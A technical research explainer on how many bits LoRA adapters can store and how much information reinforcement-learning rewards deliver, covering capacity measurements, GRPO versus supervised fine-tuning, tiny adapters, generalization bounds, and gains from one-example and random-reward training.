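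The adapter's position in the network greatly affected how much it stored. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. In the first version, Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters each. Those in the attention layers stored 1.30 bits per parameter, and those in the MLP layers stored 2.43. Thinking Machines similarly found that attention-only adapters learned less well than MLP-only adapters of about the same size, both in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

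Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the MLP layers hold the memories. They trained a one-layer model on one set of sequences and then on another, and the model forgot the first set. When they put the old MLP weights back but kept the new attention weights, the model regained some of the lost recall.

An adapter's capacity also depends on its frozen base model. In the first version, the same adapter stored 98% of its data when the base model was pre-trained on Wikipedia and 29% when it had random weights. Full fine-tuning of the random model stored 99%, so the data could fit in a model of that size. A bits-per-parameter figure measured on one base model may therefore be wrong for another.

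Tan and colleagues also trained rank-1 adapters on two ordinary Qwen2.5 language models. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, an adapter trained on 1,600 sequences for 4,000 steps stored 57%, 76% or 86% of the bits, depending on the learning rate. The highest figure is about 970,000 bits, or roughly 1.8 bits per parameter, since a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of this model has about 550,000 parameters. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the highest measurement was 2.00 bits per parameter. The adapter's capacity may be higher, because this measurement came from the largest data set they tried.

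With these models, the method can miss partial memorisation. Listing the tokens of a random sequence takes 704 bits, but before training the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed an average of 1,068 because its predictions suit real text. With the largest data set, training lowered this to about 840 bits on sequences it had not seen. No training sequence fell below 704 bits within 16,000 steps, so the formula gave zero. The adapter had learned what random tokens look like and may have partly memorised some sequences, but the formula counts neither.

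### The same adapter trained on answers and on rewards

An adapter's capacity is the most it can store, not how much training stores in it. To find out how much training stores, Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter in two ways. It had rank 4 and covered every linear layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for a total of about 2.2 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it could hold more than 4 million bits.

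One set of adapters learned from the correct answers by supervised fine-tuning, and the other learned by GRPO, with eight attempts per prompt and a reward of 1 when the response's first line began with the correct answer. Both made three passes over the training prompts. The tasks in the first version were three-digit arithmetic and looking up values in records.

Real tasks have patterns to learn, so a better prediction is no longer proof of memory. Tan and colleagues therefore started with the total improvement on the correct answers y* to a set of questions D:

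$$W(D)=\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y^*\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)}$$

A model that has learned to add will improve on new sums as well as on those in its training data. The first version of the measurement therefore subtracted the improvement on unseen questions, scaled to the same number of questions, from the improvement on training questions, and counted the remainder as information about the particular training examples.

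The revised paper reports that, at equal accuracy, the supervised adapter stores 193 bits of example-specific information and the GRPO adapter stores 57. In the first version, the GRPO estimate was zero to within its margin of error. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of the adapter's capacity, so limited capacity cannot explain the difference.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in either total, because it subtracts one large total from another. For record lookup in the first version, a supervised adapter that answered every question correctly had an excess of −368 bits. The result was the same after 300 and 800 steps, probably because the base model found the unseen answers slightly harder to predict. The ratio of 193 to 57 is therefore less certain than the direction of the difference.

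Memory of specific training examples differs from skill at the task. On arithmetic in the first version, GRPO reached 92.5% accuracy on unseen questions and improved its predictions of the training answers by 1,274 bits, which was not measurably more than its improvement on unseen questions. The supervised adapter reached 93.2% and improved by 1,519 bits, of which only 96 were specific to the training examples. Further supervised training, from 300 to 800 steps, raised the example-specific part to 271 bits but accuracy only to 94.5%.

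The 1,274 bits also don't measure how much space the skill takes up. A rule that makes each of a thousand answers one bit easier to predict adds 1,000 bits to W, even if one bit of feedback was enough to select the rule.

### Secrets that a reward cannot teach

Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in the training data. Each was a code that appeared only as the correct answer to a question, never in a prompt, so the model could later produce it only from memory or by guessing. When the secrets were two-digit codes, the supervised adapter stored 92% of their bits and the GRPO adapter stored none.

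A random two-digit code carries 6.6 bits, and supervised fine-tuning supplies all of them each time the answer appears. Under GRPO, with eight attempts in each of three passes, a secret that occurs once in the data gets 24 guesses. If all 24 were different, there would be a 24% chance of finding the code, and otherwise 76 candidates would remain. The rewards would deliver on average

$$\log_2 100-0.76\log_2 76=1.9\text{ bits}$$

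The rewards could therefore have delivered up to 29% of the secret, yet the adapter kept none of it. Much of this loss comes from the training rule, because GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt fails. If the policy guessed at random, 79% of such secrets would never produce a success. GRPO's learning rate was also a tenth of the supervised one, and a penalty for moving away from the base model may have helped erase the effect of an occasional lucky guess.

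The first version used eight-digit codes, which carry 26.6 bits each. The chance of finding a code in 24 guesses is about one in four million, so the rewards carry almost no information about the code. After supervised training, the codes the model had seen most often ranked first among 10,000 candidates, while after GRPO they ranked no better than chance.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a reward can make behaviour the base model already produces more or less likely, but cannot add a fact that the model would never produce. This limit isn't absolute, since a policy that made hundreds of millions of guesses would probably find an eight-digit code and could then reinforce it. In practice, rewards mainly carry information about which of the policy's likely responses succeed. That can be enough to improve its arithmetic, but not to teach it a random code, which has no pattern it could learn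 from other questions.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded models for correct answers about harmless facts, and the models became more likely to reveal email addresses they had already memorised. The training data contained no personal information, so the rewards must have made stored information easier to reach.

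Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that reinforcement learning can also leave traces of its training questions in a model. The one-bit limit does not rule this out, because it applies only to information beyond what the prompt contains. When a policy restates the question in a successful response, training reinforces those words too.

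## What do low-rank results show about the bits that reinforcement learning delivers?

The size of a successful adapter puts an upper limit on how many bits the task needed, not on how many the feedback delivered. Researchers sometimes conclude that rewards delivered few bits because an adapter with room for few bits is enough for reinforcement learning. One of the experiments behind this argument changed a 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour with 26 bytes.

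### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

For *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on competition problems from MATH and grade-school word problems from GSM8K, rewarding only correct final answers. The researchers compared adapters of several ranks with full fine-tuning and tried a range of learning rates for each. They chose a Llama model because recent Qwen models were pre-trained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

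At its best learning rate, a rank-1 adapter matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning to within the noise of the runs. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. Adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same pace as the fully fine-tuned model and did about as well on AIME problems. Both also developed the same behaviors, such as backtracking and checking their own work.

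The researchers had expected this result from a simple calculation. On MATH, the rewards could deliver at most 320,000 bits, one for each attempt. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters and, at roughly two bits per parameter, could hold about 6 million bits, 19 times as many as the rewards could deliver. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training episodes could deliver at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the model's results.

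In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first on two large sets of example responses, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines estimates that such text carries about one bit per token. At that rate, an adapter that can hold 6 million bits would be full after 600 solutions of 10,000 tokens each if it had to store every detail. Thinking Machines notes that a model needs to store less than this to predict new text, but the adapters still fell behind roughly as expected if capacity were the limit.

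### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA needs more than a million parameters on a model of this size. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a smaller kind of adapter called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Bigr)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. The main experiments used two of these directions. Each Pᵢ is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the u numbers vᵢ, and many weight matrices can share them. In the extreme case, training adjusts the whole model through a single number.

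Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, stored at 16 bits each. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, so the trained adapter can hold at most 208 bits of information. The training run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which gives up to 90,000 rewards. If each problem has one correct answer, twelve attempts can deliver at most log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, about that answer, so the whole run can deliver at most about 28,000 bits. The true total is unknown, but even a tenth of a bit per problem would add up to 750 bits, more than three times what the adapter can hold. The rewards therefore probably delivered far more bits than the adapter stored.

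Morris and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning. A reference solution contains the method, the wording and the layout, and the supervised objective doesn't distinguish which of these matter for getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success correlate with high rewards, while irrelevant features vary at random and cancel out over many samples. The useful signal is small but has little noise, so a tiny adapter can hold it.

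This account is plausible, but it does not show that supervised training needs a larger adapter because it delivers more bits. Both methods trained the same 13 parameters, and reinforcement learning found a setting that scores 91%. Supervised training could have reached that setting too, but it settled on a different one because its objective was to predict the text of the solutions. The paper also notes that the outcome might change if the examples were the model's own outputs instead of reference answers.

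### A second baseline and a second model family

The same paper reports a smaller gain on GSM8K in another experiment. There the researchers trained on 8,523 of the hardest MATH problems, following the settings of an earlier project called SimpleRL, and tested the models on six benchmarks:

| Trainable parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
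| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

The untrained model scores 88.2% here and 76% in the first experiment. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from the SimpleRL project's published results, and measured the 76% themselves. They do not explain the 12-point difference. Scores on this kind of test can depend heavily on the prompt and on how the grader extracts the answer, so some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points on GSM8K.

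The average over six benchmarks is better evidence that the adapter improved more than formatting. Training 13 parameters raised that average by 9.8 points, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. However, the starting scores again came from someone else's evaluation, and 64% of the rise came from two small competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With a single parameter, Qwen3-8B improved by about five points on GSM8K, while Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in architecture or pre-training, and they mention evidence that Qwen's pre-training data contained similar problems. If it did, the adapter may mainly have made it easier for Qwen to use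 solutions it had already seen.

The possible contamination most affects the most extreme figure, 208 bits. That result comes from the Qwen family, which Thinking Machines avoided in its main comparison for this reason. For Llama, 500 parameters at 16 bits each come to 8,000 bits, which is 38 times as many but still well below the rewards' ceiling of 28,000 bits. The results also cover only mathematics.

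### Stored bits and guarantees about new problems

A small adapter has a practical advantage besides its size: it has little room to memorise its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a guarantee. Suppose someone can write down the trained adapter in C bits, using a code fixed before training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is then at least its accuracy on the training problems minus

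$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here m is the number of training problems and n is the number of responses per problem used to measure accuracy. The penalty grows with C because up to 2^C adapters have descriptions of that length, and the more candidates there are, the more likely one of them is to do well on the training problems by luck.

The researchers first trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then used this model as the teacher for a student with a 3,984-parameter TinyLoRA adapter. The student learned from the teacher's score for every token, as in on-policy distillation. Finally, the researchers rounded each parameter in the student's adapter to one of five values and compressed the result.

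| Task | Adapter size in bits |
|---|---|
| Programming | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 |
| Mathematics | 7,726 |
| Database queries | 7,987 |

These totals leave out the frozen model, the directions taken from its weights and the random matrices, because they are fixed before training. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. On all four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 percentage points.

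For mathematics, with 456,285 training problems and 64 responses per problem, the formula gives a penalty of 8.6 points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems adds 2.2 points. An adapter of 6 million bits, about what a rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model can store, would have a penalty of about 240 points, which is too large for the formula to guarantee anything.

Zhu and colleagues ran their teachers for 200 steps of 512 episodes, or 102,400 episodes. On the three tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, the teacher therefore received at most 102,400 bits, and an adapter of 3,426 to 7,726 bits reproduced most of what it had learned. The bound depends only on the final adapter, not on how it was found, so the researchers use a large adapter for the search and count only the bits in the small one.

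### Bits needed and bits delivered

Let S be the target, F the feedback from a whole run, A the trained adapter and C the adapter's size in bits. For an adapter that learns about S only through the feedback,

$$I(A;S)\;\le\;\min\bigl(I(F;S),\,C\bigr)$$

The adapter can store at most C bits, its capacity, and no more than the feedback delivered. Good performance shows only that C bits were enough, and the feedback may have delivered many more.

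Suppose a model usually answers at once and gets 76% of problems right, but gets 91% right when it writes out its working. Recording which method to use takes one bit. A trainer could collect 90,000 rewards, carrying thousands of bits about the answers to particular problems, and the adapter would still need to store only that one bit. The same would be true if the trainer provided worked solutions or long critiques instead.

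The adapter's size also doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the right setting. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the *complexity* of a task given a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it can use the model's weights. A program might contain an adapter, a prompt or some compressed training examples. Only the finished program counts towards the length, not the work that went into finding it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers look for short programs that reach the score, and the length of each one is an upper limit on the complexity.

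A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pre-trained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The three pre-trained models in the study started at between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest successful programs usually contained a prompt or a few examples, and none of the methods used reinforcement learning. A few thousand bits can therefore produce a large gain on this benchmark however the model receives them, so the small size of a successful adapter is not specific to training with rewards.

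The number of bits needed also depends on the starting model. For the pre-trained Olmo3-7B, reaching the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found on GSM8K took a program of about 5 million bits. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. They note that the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference. The 13-parameter experiment also began with a post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so earlier training may already have taught it much of what it needed.

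Small adapters can also learn from distillation, which gives much denser feedback than reinforcement learning. This does not fit the explanation that reinforcement learning succeeds with small adapters because its rewards carry few bits, since denser feedback should then need larger adapters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training rank-32 adapters to match the predictions of models that had already been through reinforcement learning. With only 100 problems, the adapters matched their teachers' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all four pairs of models tested. The adapters had only 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base models, but that is still millions, so this is not a demanding test of capacity.

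Zhu and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using TinyLoRA adapters with room for only a few thousand bits. They trained some on a teacher's token scores and others directly on rewards, without a teacher. After the same number of steps, the students trained on token scores earned rewards about 10% higher on average in mathematics. This makes sense if the denser feedback from token scores helped the student find good adapter values sooner and those values took few bits to store.

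The adapter's required size seems to depend more on how much new material the model must retain than on how many bits arrive per episode. The supervised runs at Thinking Machines are also consistent with this. In those runs, the model had to predict the text of many varied responses, and each new response added details that the adapter could use.

Thinking Machines reasons in the opposite direction, inferring from the small number of bits delivered that a small adapter is enough, and this inference is safer. If the rewards deliver at most 320,000 bits about the target, an adapter with room for 6 million bits can hold them all. However, each update also depends on which responses the policy happened to write, and this sampling noise could in principle use up the adapter's capacity. The success of the rank-1 runs suggests that the noise mostly averages out in practice, as Morris and colleagues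 argue.

### Failures that capacity cannot explain

Not every study finds that rank 1 is enough. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compares ranks 1, 8, 16 and 32 and reports better results at 16 and 32. It recommends a moderate rank so that the adapter can express complex changes in reasoning. But a rank-1 adapter on a billion-parameter model can hold over a million bits. Unless the rewards delivered more than that, the larger adapters must have done better for another reason, such as being easier to train.

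Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found the reverse pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, using the same learning rate and schedule for every rank:

| Trainable part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 79.3% |
| Rank 16 | 76.2% |
| Rank 64 | 73.1% |
| Rank 128 | 4.7% |
| Rank 256 | 2.3% |
| All weights | 77.3% |

Rank 1's small lead over full fine-tuning is weak evidence that it is better, because full fine-tuning varied by about 7.5 points between random seeds. The collapse at high ranks is much too large to be chance. A rank-256 adapter can represent everything a rank-1 adapter can, so lack of capacity cannot explain its failure. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately and saw no such collapse with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, schedule and training length, and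 acknowledge that tuning each rank separately might move the point of collapse.

On logic puzzles, a rank-8 LoRA adapter scored 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning. The adapter had 22 million parameters, enough to store about 44 million bits, while one pass over 10,000 puzzles with eight attempts each gives only 80,000 rewards. Each method had only one run, but if the gap is real, lack of capacity is not the cause.

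The frozen model mattered more than the adapter. Under the same training that took Qwen3-8B to 79%, LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus 8B never scored above 2.7% on the hard mathematics problems, and other kinds of adapter stayed below 4%. These adapters had about as much capacity as the ones on Qwen, but the models could solve almost none of the problems, so their rewards would also have carried very few bits.

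### Denser rewards with the same adapters

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, tested the effect of reward density directly by changing only the density and keeping the model and training rule the same. The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of reward. One set of runs received a pass or fail for each response, another received a score for each reasoning step from a Math-Shepherd reward model, and a third received a score for every token from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. Gernitis trained five adapter ranks and the full model with each kind of reward on three random seeds, for a total of 54 runs. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

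| Trainable part | Pass or fail | Step scores, at their peak | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Rank 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Rank 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| All weights | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with each of the three kinds of reward, and higher ranks brought no consistent benefit. The test set had only 100 problems, so each measurement had a standard error of about five points, and the experiment could have missed small differences.

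The step-score column needs further caution because accuracy in those runs later collapsed to about zero, by training steps 60 to 80, at every rank and under full fine-tuning. The training rule credited each token with the sum of all later step scores and counted every new line as a step. Responses with many lines therefore produced very large advantages, whose standard deviation peaked at about 9, compared with 1 or less for the other two kinds of reward. The policy learned to write more and more steps until it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving an answer. The reward model was not given the correct answer, so it could not penalise this. Token scores also led to longer responses, but the teacher that the policy imitated did finish with answers.

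Gernitis predicted that denser rewards would need higher ranks, and concludes that the capacity hypothesis is "falsified". That conclusion holds only if the denser rewards delivered more bits than a rank-1 adapter could store. Gernitis does not check this, but the published settings allow a rough calculation.

We first need the number of parameters, which at rank 1 is the total number of inputs and outputs of the matrices the adapter covers. The configuration file for Qwen3-1.7B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the dimensions:

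| Matrices in each layer | Inputs plus outputs |
|---|---|
| Attention query and output | 2 × 4,096 |
| Attention key and value | 2 × 3,072 |
| Three MLP matrices | 3 × 8,192 |
| Total for one layer | 38,912 |

The adapter has 1,089,536 parameters across 28 layers, so at two bits per parameter it can hold about 2.2 million bits. Gernitis instead gives a capacity of roughly 4rd bits for an adapter of rank r on a model of width d, which is 8,192 bits at rank 1. That figure is for a single square matrix. The whole adapter covered 196 matrices and can hold about 266 times as much.

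Each run lasted 100 training steps with 16 responses per step, or 1,600 episodes. To fill a rank-1 adapter, each episode would have to deliver about 1,360 new bits, but a pass-or-fail reward delivers at most one. Step scores would also fall far short unless each response had hundreds of steps with informative scores that were independent of one another.

Token scores could come closer to filling the adapter. At 1,536 tokens per response, a run contains at most 2.46 million tokens, so the scores would fill the adapter if each delivered 0.89 bits of new information. Before training, responses averaged about 790 tokens, and at that length each score would need to deliver 1.7 bits. These amounts are possible because a score can take more than two values, but many scores are probably redundant, as in other distillation runs. At rank 4, each score would need to deliver at least 3.5 bits to fill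 the adapter.

The denser rewards may therefore never have exceeded the capacity of even the smallest adapter. If so, the capacity hypothesis predicts that rank makes no difference, as Gernitis observed. The experiment still shows that rank 1 was enough for these gains on this task, and that a badly designed step reward can do more harm than a small adapter.

Training for longer would not answer the question either, because the 13-parameter result suggests that an adapter can perform well on mathematics without storing most of the feedback. A better test would use material that the model has to store in full, such as random codes.

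Suppose researchers made up 20,000 names and gave each a random ten-digit binary code, for a total of 200,000 bits. The policy would see a name and try to write its code. Some runs would give a pass or fail for the whole code, and others would mark each digit and compute a separate advantage for it. The researchers would test each kind of feedback with a TinyLoRA adapter, whose 4,000 16-bit parameters can hold at most 64,000 bits, and with a rank-1 LoRA, which can hold all 200,000.

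Over 100 attempts at each name, pass-or-fail rewards could deliver at most about 22,000 bits, which would fit in either adapter. Digit marks could deliver all 200,000. To get a fraction a of the digits right, an adapter must store at least 200,000 × (1 − h(a)) bits, so the smaller one could get no more than about 82% right. If the hypothesis about capacity is correct, the larger adapter should do better than the smaller one with digit marks, but the two should do about equally well with pass-or-fail rewards.

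The researchers would also need to train both adapters on the codes with supervised fine-tuning, to check that the larger one can learn more of them. If it learned more that way but not from digit marks, the limit would come from the training rule rather than the adapter's capacity.

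## Why can so few bits change a model so much?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores sharply within a few hundred steps, even though each step provides little outside information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 49.4% to 78.5%. Each step used 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, and each attempt's reward carried at most one bit, so the rewards could deliver at most 614,400 bits over the whole run. That is 77 kilobytes, while the model's weights take up about 15 gigabytes.

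Researchers have suggested that the bits in rewards are unusually relevant, that the base model already has the skills and the reward only selects among them, and that the improvement is narrow. All three could be partly right.

### Relevant bits

Next-token training makes a model predict every token, including wording and layout that don't affect whether an answer is right. A pass-or-fail reward depends only on whether the answer is right. On this view, the reward's one bit is nearly all relevant to the task, while most of the bits in a text are noise. An update on text pushes the weights in many directions at once, and only a small part of that push helps the model solve the task. Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their 13-parameter adapter learned more from rewards than from worked solutions.

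However, relevance cannot mean that rewards contain more information about the task, because a perfect learner would learn no more from a verdict than from the right answer. Relevance may explain why a model wastes most of the bits in a text, but it doesn't explain why the few bits in the rewards are enough to change the model so much.

Another argument for relevance is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually improves it less than a policy gradient does, even though fine-tuning trains it on every token. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports a related test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training only on successful attempts raised the model's MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%. Training that also made failed attempts less likely raised it to 50.2%.

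This comparison does not test relevance. The policy generated every token, so the verdicts were the only source of information about the right answers, and both versions had the same verdicts. The difference is that the weaker version did not use the failures.

Noise itself seems to matter. When trainers lower the learning rate late in pre-training, the loss often drops quickly, even though the data are the same kind as before. Smaller steps average out more of the noise, so a sudden improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model has received much new information.

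### Skills the base model already has

Choosing among k behaviours that a model can already produce takes at most log₂ k bits, however complex the behaviours are.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the improvement depended on a skill that Qwen already had.

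*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* looks for selection at the level of single tokens. The researchers compared four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. At every position in the base model's responses, they recorded which token the trained version would have ranked first. The two models' top tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained version's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five. The base model was usually unsure where the top tokens differed, with entropy about 8 to 13 times as high as where they matched.

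The researchers then had the base model write the responses, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's exactly, because both models always wrote their top-ranked token, so correcting every disagreement reproduced the trained model's response. In a more informative test, the researchers substituted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above a threshold, without checking for disagreement. This recovered all of the gain for one pair of models, nearly all for another and part of it for the other two.

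Small local changes can still add up to a response that the base model would almost never write. In a 1,000-token response, 2% of positions is 20 tokens. If the base model gave each preferred token a 20% chance, it would choose all 20 about once in a hundred trillion attempts. So even if every token is among the base model's top five choices, the base model may not have been able to solve the problem in practice.

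The adapters matched these trained models after only 100 problems, but they learned from the models' token probabilities, not from rewards. Their success shows that the change is easy to copy from a model that already has it, but not that rewards on 100 problems are enough to produce it.

Another method in the paper, ReasonMaxxer, comes closer to showing that. It has four steps:

1. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 problems.
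2. The trainer keeps 50 problems on which some attempts passed and others failed.
3. At positions with high entropy, the update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.
4. Everywhere else, the update holds the model close to its original predictions.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column covers publicly released models that other groups trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning.

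| Base model | Before training | ReasonMaxxer | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.2% | 24.6% and 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 47.2% | 41.0% and 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 44.0% | 40.9% and 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 8.9% | 5.5% |

ReasonMaxxer uses verdicts and advantages much as GRPO does, but on a fixed set of attempts, although the paper describes it as free of reinforcement learning. Its 3,000 verdicts carry at most 3,000 bits. If each problem has one correct answer, they carry at most 659 bits (150 × log₂ 21) about the answers. Choosing the threshold and the final checkpoint on held-out problems adds a few more bits. This is strong evidence that a few thousand bits can be enough when the base model already solves some of the problems. Mistral-7B, which solved very few, improved little with either method.

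### Training on one problem

An even smaller training set can work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on only an algebra problem about the wind pressure on a sail raised MATH-500 accuracy to 74.0%.

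The model could already do nearly all of the sail problem and had trouble only with the final cube root, of 2,048. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, and 6.3% of the model's first answers matched it. By the model's own probabilities, learning that answer therefore took −log₂ 0.063, or 4.0 bits. Each training step included 1,024 attempts, so the rewards almost certainly revealed the stored answer in the first step, and a perfect learner could have learned nothing more about it after that.

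The model's accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, but its average on the six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. By step 1,860, it was mixing multilingual gibberish into its working on the training problem, yet it still wrote readable solutions to test problems and solved 74% of MATH-500.

Wang and colleagues also changed the stored answer. In one run, they removed the reward and kept only the *entropy loss*, a term that encourages the model to vary its output.

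| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Stored answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model could learn to give, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong answer that the model never gave | 64.4% |
| No reward, entropy loss only | 63.4% |

The run without a reward produced about 70% of the gain, so most of the improvement on this test required no information from rewards. Much of the improvement probably came from format. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave an answer, and the researchers attribute a large part of the gain to correcting such failures, whether the model was trained on one problem or the full set. Rewarding the wrong answer "4" did worse than giving no reward, so the content of the reward still mattered.

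Rewards also mattered more on the harder tests. Training with entropy loss alone raised the six-benchmark average to only 25.0%, a gain about two fifths as large as the one from training on the geometry problem with rewards.

The method worked less well on other models. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score from 17.5% to 19.0%, but training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%. Shao and colleagues found that the method worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on the other model families they tested.

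### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Trained on these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

The rewards could not have indicated which answers were right. Many of the rewarded responses happened to be correct, but that doesn't help, because GRPO compares each response with its group's average. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the effects of rewarding and penalising correct responses cancel out on average.

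Part of the gain came from the model writing code more often, with the share of answers containing code rising from 65% to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the total gain.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the training rule favoured this habit through *clipping*. GRPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch, and clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability too far from its starting value. With the usual limit of 20%, the update stops raising a token that began at 2% once it passes 2.4%, while a token that began at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

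*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses the upper and lower limits separately. The upper limit makes the policy more predictable, as in the example. The lower limit keeps the policy more varied by stopping the update from further reducing the probability of unlikely tokens. When both limits are 20%, the upper one has the larger effect.

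This depends on how concentrated the model's predictions are before training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct initially gave one token a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. Random rewards left the entropy roughly constant in a model with random weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly. In Park and colleagues' experiments, random rewards made Qwen, Llama and OLMo models all more predictable, although the earlier gains in accuracy appeared mainly in Qwen. Greater predictability helps only if the model's most likely behaviour is good.

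In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the gains. In their repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had seen no comparable gain in their main runs without clipping, but other random seeds gave large rises and falls. Results vary too much between runs for a few of them to settle whether clipping is the cause.

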